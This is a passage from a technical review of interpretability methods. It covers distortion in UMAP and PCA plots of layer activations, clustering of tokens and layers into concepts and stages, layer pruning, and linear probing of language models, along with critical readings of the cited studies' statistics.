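Rerunning the algorithm with a different random seed is a useful check, but it can miss false patterns. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. For some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed between runs. For points drawn from a plain three-dimensional bell curve, the plots barely changed, but they all showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution does not have.

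The researchers suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run, aligning the resulting plots and taking each point's median position. Noise of 1 to 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on the quality measures, but higher levels blurred neighbourhoods.

### Why points move between layers

To compare layers, researchers often draw one plot per layer and look for texts that change position between plots. If they project each layer separately, texts can change position even where the model has barely changed their representations.

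PCA can flip an axis, because a direction and its opposite explain the same variance. It can also swap axes. Suppose the variance along a topic direction is 5.1 at layer 10 and 5.0 at layer 11, while the variance along a text-length direction rises from 5.0 to 5.1. Topic is then on the horizontal axis in the first plot and on the vertical axis in the second, so nearly every point jumps. With t-SNE and UMAP, clusters can also change places, because these methods put little weight on the clusters' relative positions.

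Rotating, reflecting and rescaling each plot to fit the previous one removes flips and swaps. It can't undo a rearrangement of clusters.

A **shared PCA basis** works for layers of one model because they have the same coordinates. The researcher stacks the activation matrices of all layers, runs PCA once and uses the same two directions throughout. These directions fit each layer less well than its own components would. Later layers also tend to influence the directions most, because residual stream vectors get longer with depth. Normalising the vectors first reduces this problem. Centring each layer separately also helps, because otherwise the first component may mostly show which layer a point came from.

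**Aligned UMAP** fits the plots for all layers together and penalises movement of the same text between neighbouring layers. This makes the plots easy to follow, but some of their stability comes from the penalty, which can hide a real reorganisation if it is too strong.

A third option is to learn a fixed projection from activations to the plane, as parametric UMAP does with a neural network. *Ptolemy* (2026) uses this method to map data analyses, so that each analysis stays in the same place whenever a user returns. However, a projection learned from one layer may fit another badly. *Ptolemy* also ranks which points are close together as the most trustworthy information on such a map, followed by which group a point belongs to. It treats a long distance as a sign that two analyses are unrelated, but not as a measure of how unrelated they are. De Bodt and colleagues, by contrast, advise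 against interpreting the distances between clusters at all.

### LayerFlow

Linked plots leave the points where the projection put them and draw lines between each word's positions in successive layers. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, built a tool around this idea that also displays signs of distortion. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

- Transformation uncertainty arises because reducing the vectors to two dimensions loses information.
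- Representation uncertainty arises because the plot is only one of many possible pictures of the data, and clutter or the positions of points can mislead the eye.
- Interpretation uncertainty concerns the reason why points are close, since words can have similar vectors because of meaning, grammar, position or something nobody has thought of.

A user picks a word, such as "strike", and the tool collects its vectors at each layer from every sentence that contains it. It projects them with PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP and places the plots side by side. Lines from the same cluster merge into broad bands, as in a flow chart. To keep the bands from overlapping, the tool moves some clusters vertically, which further distorts the distances on the plot.

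To show what the projection changed, LayerFlow finds clusters separately in the full space and on the plot, and can outline both sets. It also shows the distances in each space as a coloured grid, and can draw lines from each word to its nearest neighbours in the full space. Long lines mean that the projection has pulled neighbours apart. To help users interpret the clusters, LayerFlow labels each one with its most common feature, such as a part of speech, and shows how typical the feature is of that cluster and how specific it is to it.

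Two new measures estimate false and missing neighbours. If a word's full-space cluster has n members, the tool starts from the word's point on the plot and collects the n closest points along the plot's minimum spanning tree (the shortest network linking all points). With N words in total, m of the collected points outside the cluster, and the word itself counted in both groups,

$$\text{false-neighbour rate} = \frac{m}{N - n}, \qquad \text{missing-neighbour rate} = \frac{m}{n}$$

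The same m appears in both rates because the two groups are the same size, so each wrong point replaces a right one. The rates can therefore differ widely when a cluster is very large or very small. With 150 words, a cluster of 145 and three wrong points, the false-neighbour rate is 60% and the missing-neighbour rate is 2%.

This could partly explain a result in one of the tool's case studies. For the word "post" in BERT, the false-neighbour rate was high in the first nine layers. In the early layers, the full-space clustering had put nearly all the words into one cluster. Lines drawn between nearest neighbours confirmed that the plot had also separated some real neighbours.

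One computational linguist tried the tool after a 10-minute introduction, exploring the words "strike", "cell" and "post". For "strike", PCA mixed up the neighbourhoods, while Aligned UMAP showed three clusters that mostly matched the full space. For "cell", PCA scored better and separated the biological sense from the prison sense in some layers. Neither method was better in general. The linguist concluded that a user needs to check several signs of distortion to judge a plot.

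The replication study used the word "active" to check an earlier finding that BERT's middle layers encode sentence structure. In the tool's plots of those layers, uses before a noun ("active volcano") formed one group and uses after a verb ("the volcano is active") formed another. Only one or two uses were in a different group from their nearest neighbour in the full space. The result supports the earlier finding, but the researchers knew which pattern to look for and chose a word that could show it.

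Three experts in visual analytics also gave feedback, and all preferred the flow layout to simple lines. Users found the quality measures among the hardest parts to interpret. With only four participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the tool prevents mistaken conclusions. The examples also contain at most about 150 points per layer. Nylund and colleagues add that the flows depend on the order of the plots and don't scale to many plots on one page.

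### Finding groups without the projection

Some tools find clusters in the full space and use two dimensions only to display them. Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, showed BERT's clusters through the words and phrases they contain, without a scatterplot. Three graduate students tried the tool and found various linguistic patterns, but one was sometimes overwhelmed by its complexity.

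*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) uses a method from topology to group activations. It connects any two activations closer than a threshold, raises the threshold step by step, and records when groups merge. Groups that survive over a wide range of thresholds count as real structure. A flow chart shows the mergers, and a scatterplot outlines the groups at one threshold. PCA determines where the points appear on the scatterplot but does not affect their grouping.

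In a test of 200 pictures from 10 classes in a vision transformer, homogeneity, the share of a class's pictures that fall in its largest group, was about 0.05 in the early and middle layers, the lowest possible value. It rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. Purity, the share of pictures that match their group's majority class, stayed above 0.95 throughout. High purity means little in the early layers, where the 200 pictures formed about 199 groups, because a picture alone in its group always matches the majority class. In a BERT model trained to recognise names, groups in the last layer matched types such as people and places.

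Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that this use of topology is essentially equivalent to single-linkage clustering, an older method in which a few in-between points can join two otherwise separate groups. HOLE also uses the known classes to choose which threshold to show, so its pictures favour groupings that match those classes. The researchers did not test text-generating models.

### The dispute over using such plots as evidence

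Researchers often ignore these limits. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and report that people frequently use t-SNE and UMAP to study relationships between clusters, which the methods do not preserve reliably. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds the same error in several sciences, along with wide use of PCA to look for clusters, for which it is less suitable. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) reviews visualisation tools for machine learning, and 16 of the papers it covers (30.8%) used plots such as t-SNE. Only two of the reviewed papers seemed to acknowledge the limitations of such plots, and both had chosen not to use them.

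According to de Bodt and colleagues' summary of user studies, people tend to treat the methods as black boxes and prefer eye-catching plots. How eye-catching a plot is depends partly on how clearly its classes separate, so a researcher who tries several settings and keeps the most attractive plot will tend to choose one with exaggerated clusters. These habits may explain why the errors persist.

In a 2023 paper on single-cell genomics, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that t-SNE and UMAP distort neighbourhoods and clusters too much to be used even for exploration. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data but warns that it easily misleads people who do not understand how it works.

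The defenders include de Bodt and 20 colleagues, among them the lead developer of UMAP. They argue that a plot can reveal something nobody thought to test for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or a cluster of retracted papers. They also think publishing the plot helps readers examine the results, since few readers download the data. But they say researchers should not base definitive claims on a two-dimensional plot, should test any pattern by other means, and should avoid running further analyses on the plot's coordinates.

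Irizarry and the defenders agree that the plots can suggest hypotheses, and disagree mainly about whether they belong in a paper. Chari and Pachter's objection goes further, and whether it holds depends on how reliably researchers check what they see in the plots. If two clusters seem to merge between layers 10 and 11, for example, the researcher should compare how far apart they are in the full activations at each layer before attributing the change to the model.

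## Clustering tokens, features and layers

A clustering algorithm groups points by a fixed rule instead of leaving readers to judge the groups in a scatterplot by eye. Someone still has to choose the rule, the number of groups and their names. Researchers use clustering to group the tokens at one layer, to follow features through several layers, and to divide the layers themselves into stages.

### Grouping the tokens at one layer

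Much of this work follows Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, who called a cluster of tokens with a recognisable common property a latent concept. They used hierarchical clustering with Ward's rule. Every token starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters A and B with the smallest value of

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

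where n is a cluster's size and μ its average vector. This value is the amount by which the merger increases the tokens' total squared distance from their cluster averages. Merging two single tokens that are 1 apart costs 0.5, while merging two clusters of 100 tokens whose averages are 1 apart costs 50. The mergers form a tree, and the researcher cuts it at the desired number of clusters.

Dalvi and colleagues cut the cluster tree at 1,000 clusters per layer to limit the number of clusters with over 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. They also tried two standard ways of choosing the number of clusters but found them unreliable.

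Ward's method compares every pair of tokens, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. The researchers therefore reduced 5 million tokens to about 210,000 by dropping function words and words that occurred only once or more than 10 times.

Three annotators judged 87% of a sample of 279 last-layer clusters to be meaningful. Some clusters were finer than standard grammatical categories. For example, one contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree contained decimal numbers used for money. Of the 174 labels the annotators created, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic, which may partly be because function words were missing.

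Dalvi and colleagues also matched clusters to known categories automatically, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's tokens shared a category. Only 30% of last-layer clusters matched a part of speech, but 50% did after the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad groups. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports 87% for BERT's last layer. Such percentages depend heavily on the categories and the data, so they are hard to compare between studies.

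### Cheaper methods and the number of clusters

*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (2023) describes the computing resources that hierarchical clustering needs as a fundamental limitation of the original method. The usual alternative is K-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on where the centres start.

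*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with a new one, VQLC. VQLC trains a small network to replace each activation with one of about 400 learned vectors, called codes, and to reconstruct the activation from that code. On activations from a Qwen model, hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens and failed beyond 200,000. For 500,000 tokens, K-means took 7 minutes and used 17.5 gigabytes, while VQLC took 9 minutes and used 2.5 gigabytes.

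To test whether the clusters mattered, Yu and colleagues removed a cluster's average direction from the vector behind a prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference for RoBERTa on news articles, where the change was 0.726 with VQLC, 0.722 with hierarchical clustering and 0.718 with K-means. It made a considerable difference for Llama-2 on toxic comments, where the values were 0.123, 0.080 and 0.050 respectively.

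The number of clusters, K, often matters more, because it determines which concepts a researcher can find. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) clusters the output vectors of a model's vocabulary, rather than a layer's activations, using values of K from 10 to 5,000. One cluster at K = 10 contains word stems, one at K = 1,000 contains economic terms, and one at K = 5,000 contains words about bees. If a study finds no cluster for bees at layer 10, K may have been too small.

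Methods that do not require K have other settings that also influence the number of clusters. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) cuts its tree automatically, but sets the minimum cluster size and another parameter to favour many small clusters.

### Who names the clusters

Language models now do much of the work of naming clusters. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives a model examples from 64 token clusters in 12 groups and asks it to infer each group's theme and give the clusters contrasting names. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compares human and model labels for 500 clusters and finds that the model's labels are often more consistent and expressive.

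Even consistent labels can be wrong about why the activations are close. Asking for a cluster's theme also presupposes that it has one. Dalvi and colleagues instead began by asking their annotators whether each cluster was meaningful, and the annotators judged that 36 of the 279 were not.

Yu and colleagues used three language models as judges to rank the concepts from the competing methods by how well they fitted a prediction. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings. Agreement among the judges was usually between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it fell to 0.30 for Llama on news articles.

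### Whether the same clusters come back

A researcher can check stability by clustering again with a different random seed or sample and comparing the two results. The Rand index is the share of token pairs on which the two clusterings agree, either by putting both tokens in the same cluster or by separating them. With 1,000 equal clusters, two unrelated clusterings already agree on about 99.8% of pairs, because almost every pair is separated in both. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

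$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

This score averages 0 for unrelated clusterings and is 1 for identical ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses it to compare K-means clusters of word vectors with human categories.

Yu and colleagues ran K-means and VQLC with three seeds, and the changes in confidence barely varied across seeds. The scores are therefore stable, but two runs could still cluster the tokens differently and get the same score.

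*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compares layers by the clusters their token activations form. For each layer, it uses UMAP to reduce the activations of 100,000 tokens to 50 dimensions, then applies HDBSCAN, which groups tokens in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, but it does require a minimum cluster size, which was set to 50. Across nine models, a median of 45% of tokens fell in a cluster. The share dropped from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones, so conclusions about a late layer's concepts cover less than half of its tokens.

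To score two layers, they give token i a list P_i of its degrees of membership in each cluster at one layer, and a list Q_i at the other. Their score is a Rand index for partial membership:

$$s_P(i,j) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|P_i - P_j\|_1, \qquad \text{CBA} = 1 - \text{average of } |s_P(i,j) - s_Q(i,j)|$$

The score has no correction for chance, and two tokens that belong to no cluster count as perfectly alike. If 45% of tokens belonged fully to one of many small clusters and the rest belonged to none, two unrelated layers would have a CBA of about 0.63. The colour scale of the paper's main heatmaps runs from 0.60 to 0.85, so the scores in their darkest cells may be close to chance.

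Specht and colleagues argue that CBA is more sensitive than CKA because a layer's closest neighbour stands out more from the other layers under CBA. That contrast does not show which score is more accurate. All four scores they tried picked a neighbouring layer as the best match 98 to 100% of the time, which the residual stream makes likely anyway.

Their comparison of languages does include a chance baseline. They measured how much the clusters of an English sentence overlap with those of its Mandarin translation. In Qwen3-32B, the overlap averaged 0.286 for translations, but still 0.247 for sentences paired at random. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, the values were 0.141 and 0.140.

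### Following a concept across layers

If researchers cluster each layer separately, cluster 12 at one layer has no particular relation to cluster 12 at the next. They have to match the clusters afterwards and decide when a match is too poor to count. Another approach is to learn one set of features for several layers. A crosscoder does this by extending the sparse autoencoder to many layers, so that the same few features approximate a token's activation at each of them:

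$$h_l \approx b_l + \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,l}$$

Here f_i is the strength of feature i for a token, which is the same at every layer, and d_{i,l} is the feature's direction vector at layer l. If d_{i,l} is long at layers 10 to 14 and close to zero elsewhere, the feature belongs to those layers, though someone has to decide what counts as close to zero.

Features can also split into narrower ones. *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* (Garg, Yu and Sajjad) gives the example of positive sentiment in film reviews, which may appear as separate features for words such as "great", "awesome" and "superb". Researchers then have to combine these features by hand or set arbitrary cutoffs. Different training seeds can produce different features.

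Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, try to avoid this with CLVQ-VAE, which gives each token a single code. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder slightly adjusts the token's activation at a lower layer.
2. The method replaces the result with a nearby vector from a learned list of codes. During training it chooses at random among the five nearest, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codes come into use.
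3. A decoder uses the codes to predict the activations at a higher layer.

The decoder also receives the lower-layer activations directly. Garg and colleagues included this input so that the codes could mainly represent high-level concepts. But it also means the decoder can predict the higher layer well even if the codes don't contain what passes between the layers. The method covers only one pair of layers at a time, such as layers 8 and 12 of BERT, so it does not trace a concept through the whole model.

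To test the codes, Garg and colleagues trained a probe to predict a text's label from its vector. They then removed the direction of the code for the text's most influential word and measured the probe's accuracy again. Accuracy dropped most with CLVQ-VAE in five of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with hierarchical clustering in three, with a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in two, and with each of two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one.

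*Facilitating Audits of Language Models* emphasises a 93% drop for RoBERTa on film reviews, from about 88% accuracy to 6%. It describes this as a drop in the model's accuracy, but the figures are for the probe's accuracy. The single-layer version caused a 92.8% drop, so using two layers added almost nothing here.

An accuracy of 6% is also strange for a choice between two labels, because erasing the label should reduce the probe to chance, about 50%. Reversing the probe's answers would give 94% accuracy. Removing the direction evidently moved most texts to the wrong side of the probe's boundary, which shows that the probe relies on the direction but not that the label information is gone.

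The evidence that people can understand the codes is better, though limited. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and guessed the model's prediction for each. They were right 78% of the time when the word clouds came from CLVQ-VAE and 54% when they came from hierarchical clustering.

The researcher still decides how much to merge, by choosing the length of the code list. Different concepts have to share a code when there are only 50, but when there were 1,200, RoBERTa effectively used only about 185. Garg and colleagues settled on 400, of which RoBERTa effectively used 139. The starting codes also matter. Those from ordinary K-means did best in the probe test, while those from a version of K-means based on angles did best when language models judged the results.

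### Algorithms that divide layers into stages

Researchers can also cluster the layers themselves, using the grid of similarity scores. Spectral clustering treats the layers as points in a network, with S_ij as the strength of the link between layers i and j. If D is the diagonal matrix of each layer's total link strength, then for any list f with one number per layer,

$$f^\top (D - S) f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

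If f is 1 for one group of layers and −1 for the other, the result is four times the total strength of the links between the groups. Finding the best division directly is hard, so the algorithm lets f take any values. The eigenvectors of D − S with the smallest eigenvalues then give strongly linked layers similar numbers, and K-means groups the layers by those numbers. The algorithm doesn't use the order of the layers, so a group can contain layers 0 and 27 without those in between.

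Contiguous segmentation allows only unbroken runs of layers. If q(i+1, j) rates the run from layer i+1 to layer j, the best total rating for dividing the first j layers into k runs is

$$V(j,k) = \max_{i<j}\,\big[V(i,k-1) + q(i+1,j)\big]$$

Working upwards from short runs finds the best division without trying every combination.

Both methods return as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the model has no stages. For example, in the invented six-layer model A, similarity falls steadily with the distance between layers. If we divide its layers into two consecutive runs, choosing the split with the largest gap between average similarity within runs and average similarity between them, we get layers 1–3 and 4–6.

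### Similar layers that are far apart

Methods for shrinking a model often merge or delete neighbouring layers. Usama and Jung, in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, argue that this misses most of the redundancy. Their main evidence is that non-adjacent pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 outnumber such adjacent pairs by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9 in 13 models.

A 36-layer model has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 others, however. If every pair passed the threshold, the ratio would be 17. In 12 of the 13 models, the reported ratio is below the value that the model would reach in that way, so non-adjacent pairs are less likely to be similar than adjacent ones. The exception is Gemma-2-2B, in which every pair passes:

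| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs that pass | Other pairs that pass | Reported ratio | Ratio if all pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) | 15.9 | 17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 (100%) | 376 of 465 (81%) | 12.1 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) | 12.0 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 125 of 351 (36%) | 4.8 | 13 |
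| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 (98%) | 200 of 1,081 (19%) | 4.35 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 114 of 595 (19%) | 3.6 | 17 |

The models also differ more than the main result suggests. By this measure, nearly all layers in SmolLM3-3B resemble one another, but fewer than a fifth of non-adjacent layer pairs in Qwen3-4B are similar.

The first token could account for some of the similarity. Usama and Jung average the activations at all positions of each text and do not mention excluding the first. If every text begins with the same special token, centring removes that token's contribution to CKA. But for nine of the 13 models they group the layers by cosine similarity, without centring, and a massive activation that persists from layer to layer would push those scores towards 1. They use CKA for the other four models because cosine similarity put 46 to 58% of the layers into one group.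 A dominant first token would produce such a group, but they do not test for this.

For Mistral-7B, they report that 5% of positions hold 68% of the variance. They attribute this to its sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to a limited number of earlier tokens. But that window is thousands of tokens long and their texts had only 128 tokens, so a few massive activations are a more likely cause.

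### What happened when they removed layers

Usama and Jung halve a model by dividing its layers into groups, with half as many groups as layers, and keeping the layer in each group that most changes the direction of its input. They then briefly fine-tune the smaller model. They compare the result with ShortGPT, which does no grouping and deletes the layers that change their input least. They use perplexity for the comparison, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

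Their method had lower perplexity than ShortGPT on 12 of 13 models, significantly so on 10. On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.7 in the intact model to 26.7 with their method and 44.9 with ShortGPT, so both pruned models were badly damaged. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 73% to 56% with their method and to 49% with ShortGPT. When they removed only a third of the layers, grouping gave no advantage.

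One of their own tests is evidence against their claim that the layers in a group are functionally equivalent. They kept the same groups but chose the layer most similar to the rest of its group, and perplexity on LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 35 to 450. If the layers were interchangeable, the choice of layer would hardly matter.

The evidence for allowing groups of non-adjacent layers is also thin, since it comes from one model and one seed. When layers were grouped by CKA and only the most typical layer in each group was kept, spectral clustering gave a perplexity of 48.9 and contiguous segmentation gave 82.9. ShortGPT, which doesn't group layers, did better than both, with 42.5 on the same seed.

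Usama and Jung describe the groups in Qwen2.5-7B inconsistently. Halving its 28 layers requires 14 groups, but they list six. One group combines the first three layers with the last ones, which are layers 19–27 in the introduction and 25–27 in the appendix. In the appendix version, the accuracy of reading the next token from a layer ranges from 2% to 78% within the group, so these layers hardly seem to serve the same function. The method keeps layer 27 from this group and orders the kept layers by the earliest member of each group, so layer 27 would run first in the smaller model.

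The grouping is fairly stable. When Usama and Jung replaced web text with encyclopedia articles, code or mathematics papers, the adjusted Rand index stayed at 0.84 or higher in the three models they tested. The groups are therefore unlikely to result from the particular texts used, but they may not be distinct, because an algorithm can also divide a gradual change in the same place every time.

### How many stages there are

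Usama and Jung find three phases: early, middle and late. *CAST* and Brown and colleagues also find three, but Brown's third block is a single layer. Specht and colleagues find four regions in most of the larger models, with gradual change alternating with blocks of similar layers. The count also depends on the score used, since linear CKA showed only two clear blocks in Qwen3-8B and hid the finer detail.

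*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* proposes that a model's layers fall into three stages, for forming concepts, reasoning and producing text. It compares last-token activations in two models, using questions in five languages. Activations for the same question in two languages become more similar in the middle layers and less similar near the end, while those for different questions in one language do the opposite. This is good evidence that the middle layers depend less on the language of the question. It does not show that these layers reason, because layers that only stored the question in a language-neutral form would produce the same pattern.

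The paper then splits the reasoning stage into active and idle layers. Idle layers are those with a cosine similarity above 95% to their neighbours, but the residual stream's norm grows with depth, which raises that similarity even when a layer's update matters. Harder tasks should also leave fewer layers idle, according to the paper. If so, the number of idle layers depends on the task as well as the model.

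### What would show that a boundary is real

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough tests, though on vision transformers, in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They divided the layers into contiguous blocks by similarity, replaced each block with a single layer that runs several times, and trained these layers to reproduce the activations of every original layer.

The replacement kept 96% of the accuracy of a probe trained on DINOv2, a widely used image model, when it had two such layers, and 98% when it had three. A few repeated computations can therefore imitate the network, but this doesn't establish the number of stages, because two layers did almost as well as three.

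Random divisions are a useful control. In a smaller model, blocks chosen by similarity often gave accuracy more than one standard deviation above that of random blocks, so the position of the boundaries had some effect. Jacobs and colleagues also found that swapping layers within a block of DINOv2 preserved accuracy, while swapping layers between blocks made the model collapse. But layers in different blocks also tend to be further apart, so a fair test would compare swaps over the same distance within and between blocks.

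A researcher can run a quicker check on the similarity grid by replacing each cell with the average of all cells at the same layer distance. This keeps the gradual decline in similarity but removes any boundaries. If the algorithm divides the smoothed grid almost as well as the original, the stages may be only divisions of a gradual change.

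## Reading information out of a layer: probes, vocabulary lenses and text descriptions

Similarity scores and clusters show how a layer arranges texts, but not what someone could learn about a text from its activation. To find that out, researchers train a probe to predict a property of the text from the activation, or translate the activation into words. Each method adds a decoding step, and the results depend on that step as well as on the layer.

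### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model encodes whether a sentence is in the past tense. They label a few thousand sentences, run them through the model and keep one activation h per sentence at layer 10. A linear probe turns h into a probability that the sentence is in the past tense:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Every column gets its own weight, so the probe can detect a property spread over many columns. A penalty on large weights limits how closely the probe can fit the training sentences. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on new sentences, repeats the process at every layer and plots accuracy against depth.

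Researchers usually assign a property to the layers where this curve rises or peaks. They have to compare the curve with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, which is 80% if 80% of the sentences are in the present tense. When accuracy rises between layer 10 and layer 20, it is because attention has moved information to the token that the probe reads, or because the layers in between have put the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The model hasn't gained information about the text, because it computes layer 20 from layer 10, so the token vectors at layer 20, taken together, can't contain anything about the text that those at layer 10 lacked.

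### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough training data might learn parts of speech from scratch, using the activations only to identify each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points.

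Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes with a hidden layer had low selectivity on ELMo, and that linear probes were more selective. The better layer also depended on the measure. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a researcher who wants to know how much information a layer contains should use the most accurate probe available, because a weak probe underestimates the amount. But by that standard, the text itself contains at least as much information as any layer. Restricting the probe therefore makes sense only if the researcher wants to know how easily the information can be read.

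Another check is to train a classifier on the text without the model. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for whether a user's request requires outside information, computation, or a change to an external system, such as making a booking. The probes got all three answers right for 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 test requests. Classifiers that used only word counts, short strings of characters or general-purpose sentence vectors got 83 to 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy did not depend on these models' layers. The gap was wider on 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 58 to 62% and the text classifiers 36 to 39%.

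### Readable information that the model may not use

Choo and colleagues also asked the same four models to classify the requests in words, after showing them four examples. The models got all three answers right only 54 to 69% of the time. The researchers describe the information as "structured but silent". However, the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, so part of the gap between the probes' results and the models' answers may come from the extra training. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts might do better, and they did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

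A model can also carry information that its task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy (2021) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered linguistic properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. Defenders of probing can reply that a probe only measures what information is available to later layers. To show that later layers use the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

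### BERT and the classical pipeline

The best-known claim from probing is Tenney and colleagues' finding that BERT's layers repeat the steps of older language software. They based the order partly on an average. They gave a probe access to layers 0 to l, recorded its score, and calculated the gain Δ_l from adding each new layer:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

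Very different curves can have the same expected layer. If a probe gains 9 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 22, the expected layer is (18 + 22)/10 = 4. A probe that gains all 10 points at layer 4 also has an expected layer of 4.

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, Wietse de Vries, Andreas van Cranenburgh and Malvina Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. Even within part-of-speech tagging, they found information spread over different parts of the network, so the pipeline was less neat than the averages suggested. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn (2022) re-examined the earlier probes and concluded that the separation into stages lacked conclusive support. With a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those associated with depth.

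This undermines the claim that BERT performs each step in its own group of layers, but it doesn't contradict the weaker finding that simpler properties become readable in earlier layers on average.

### Choosing the layer and the component together

Most of this work reads from only one point in each layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight recording points in every layer, including the output of attention, the feedforward neurons and the residual stream at the end. They trained over 144,000 probes, about 54,000 of them on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For these models, they used 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

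They measured the gain from each layer l and component m against the usual choice, the residual stream at the last layer:

$$g(l,m) = \text{acc}(l,m) - \text{acc}(\text{last},\, \text{stream}), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{l,\,m}\, g(l,m)$$

The table gives average accuracy over the tasks for four of the models. "Normalised" means the vector after the layer's second normalisation step, just before the feedforward step.

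| Model | Stream, last layer | Stream, 60% depth | Normalised, 60% depth | Best layer and component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Across all nine models, moving to 60% depth in the residual stream added only about 0.5 points. Reading the normalised vector at the same depth added 2.4 points, or 86% of the best possible gain. Picking the best residual-stream layer for each model recovered 39% of that gain. The joint search necessarily does at least as well as a search over layers alone, because it includes all the same options, but the size of the difference is not guaranteed.

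The best possible gain is itself optimistic because, as Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge, they found the best location by comparing test scores. With eight points in each of 16 to 48 layers, they took the highest of 128 to 384 scores per model, so the maximum is partly due to chance.

Odonnat and colleagues derived the fixed rule from the same test scores. They chose the normalised vector because it scored highest in eight of the nine models, and 60% depth because it was the average of the models' best depths. A rule with only two settings can't overfit much, and this one beat the usual choice in every model. But the best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3, so a researcher who had studied only the last two families would have recommended 50%. Deriving the rule from two families and testing it on the third would give a fairer estimate than 86%.

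The gain from normalising also can't come from extra information, because the model computes the normalised vector from the stream. Normalising probably makes the existing information easier for the probe to use. Each probe was trained on only 8 to 16 examples per label, with a penalty on large weights, so the scale of each dimension affected what it learned. Normalising every token before averaging also keeps a few long vectors from dominating the average.

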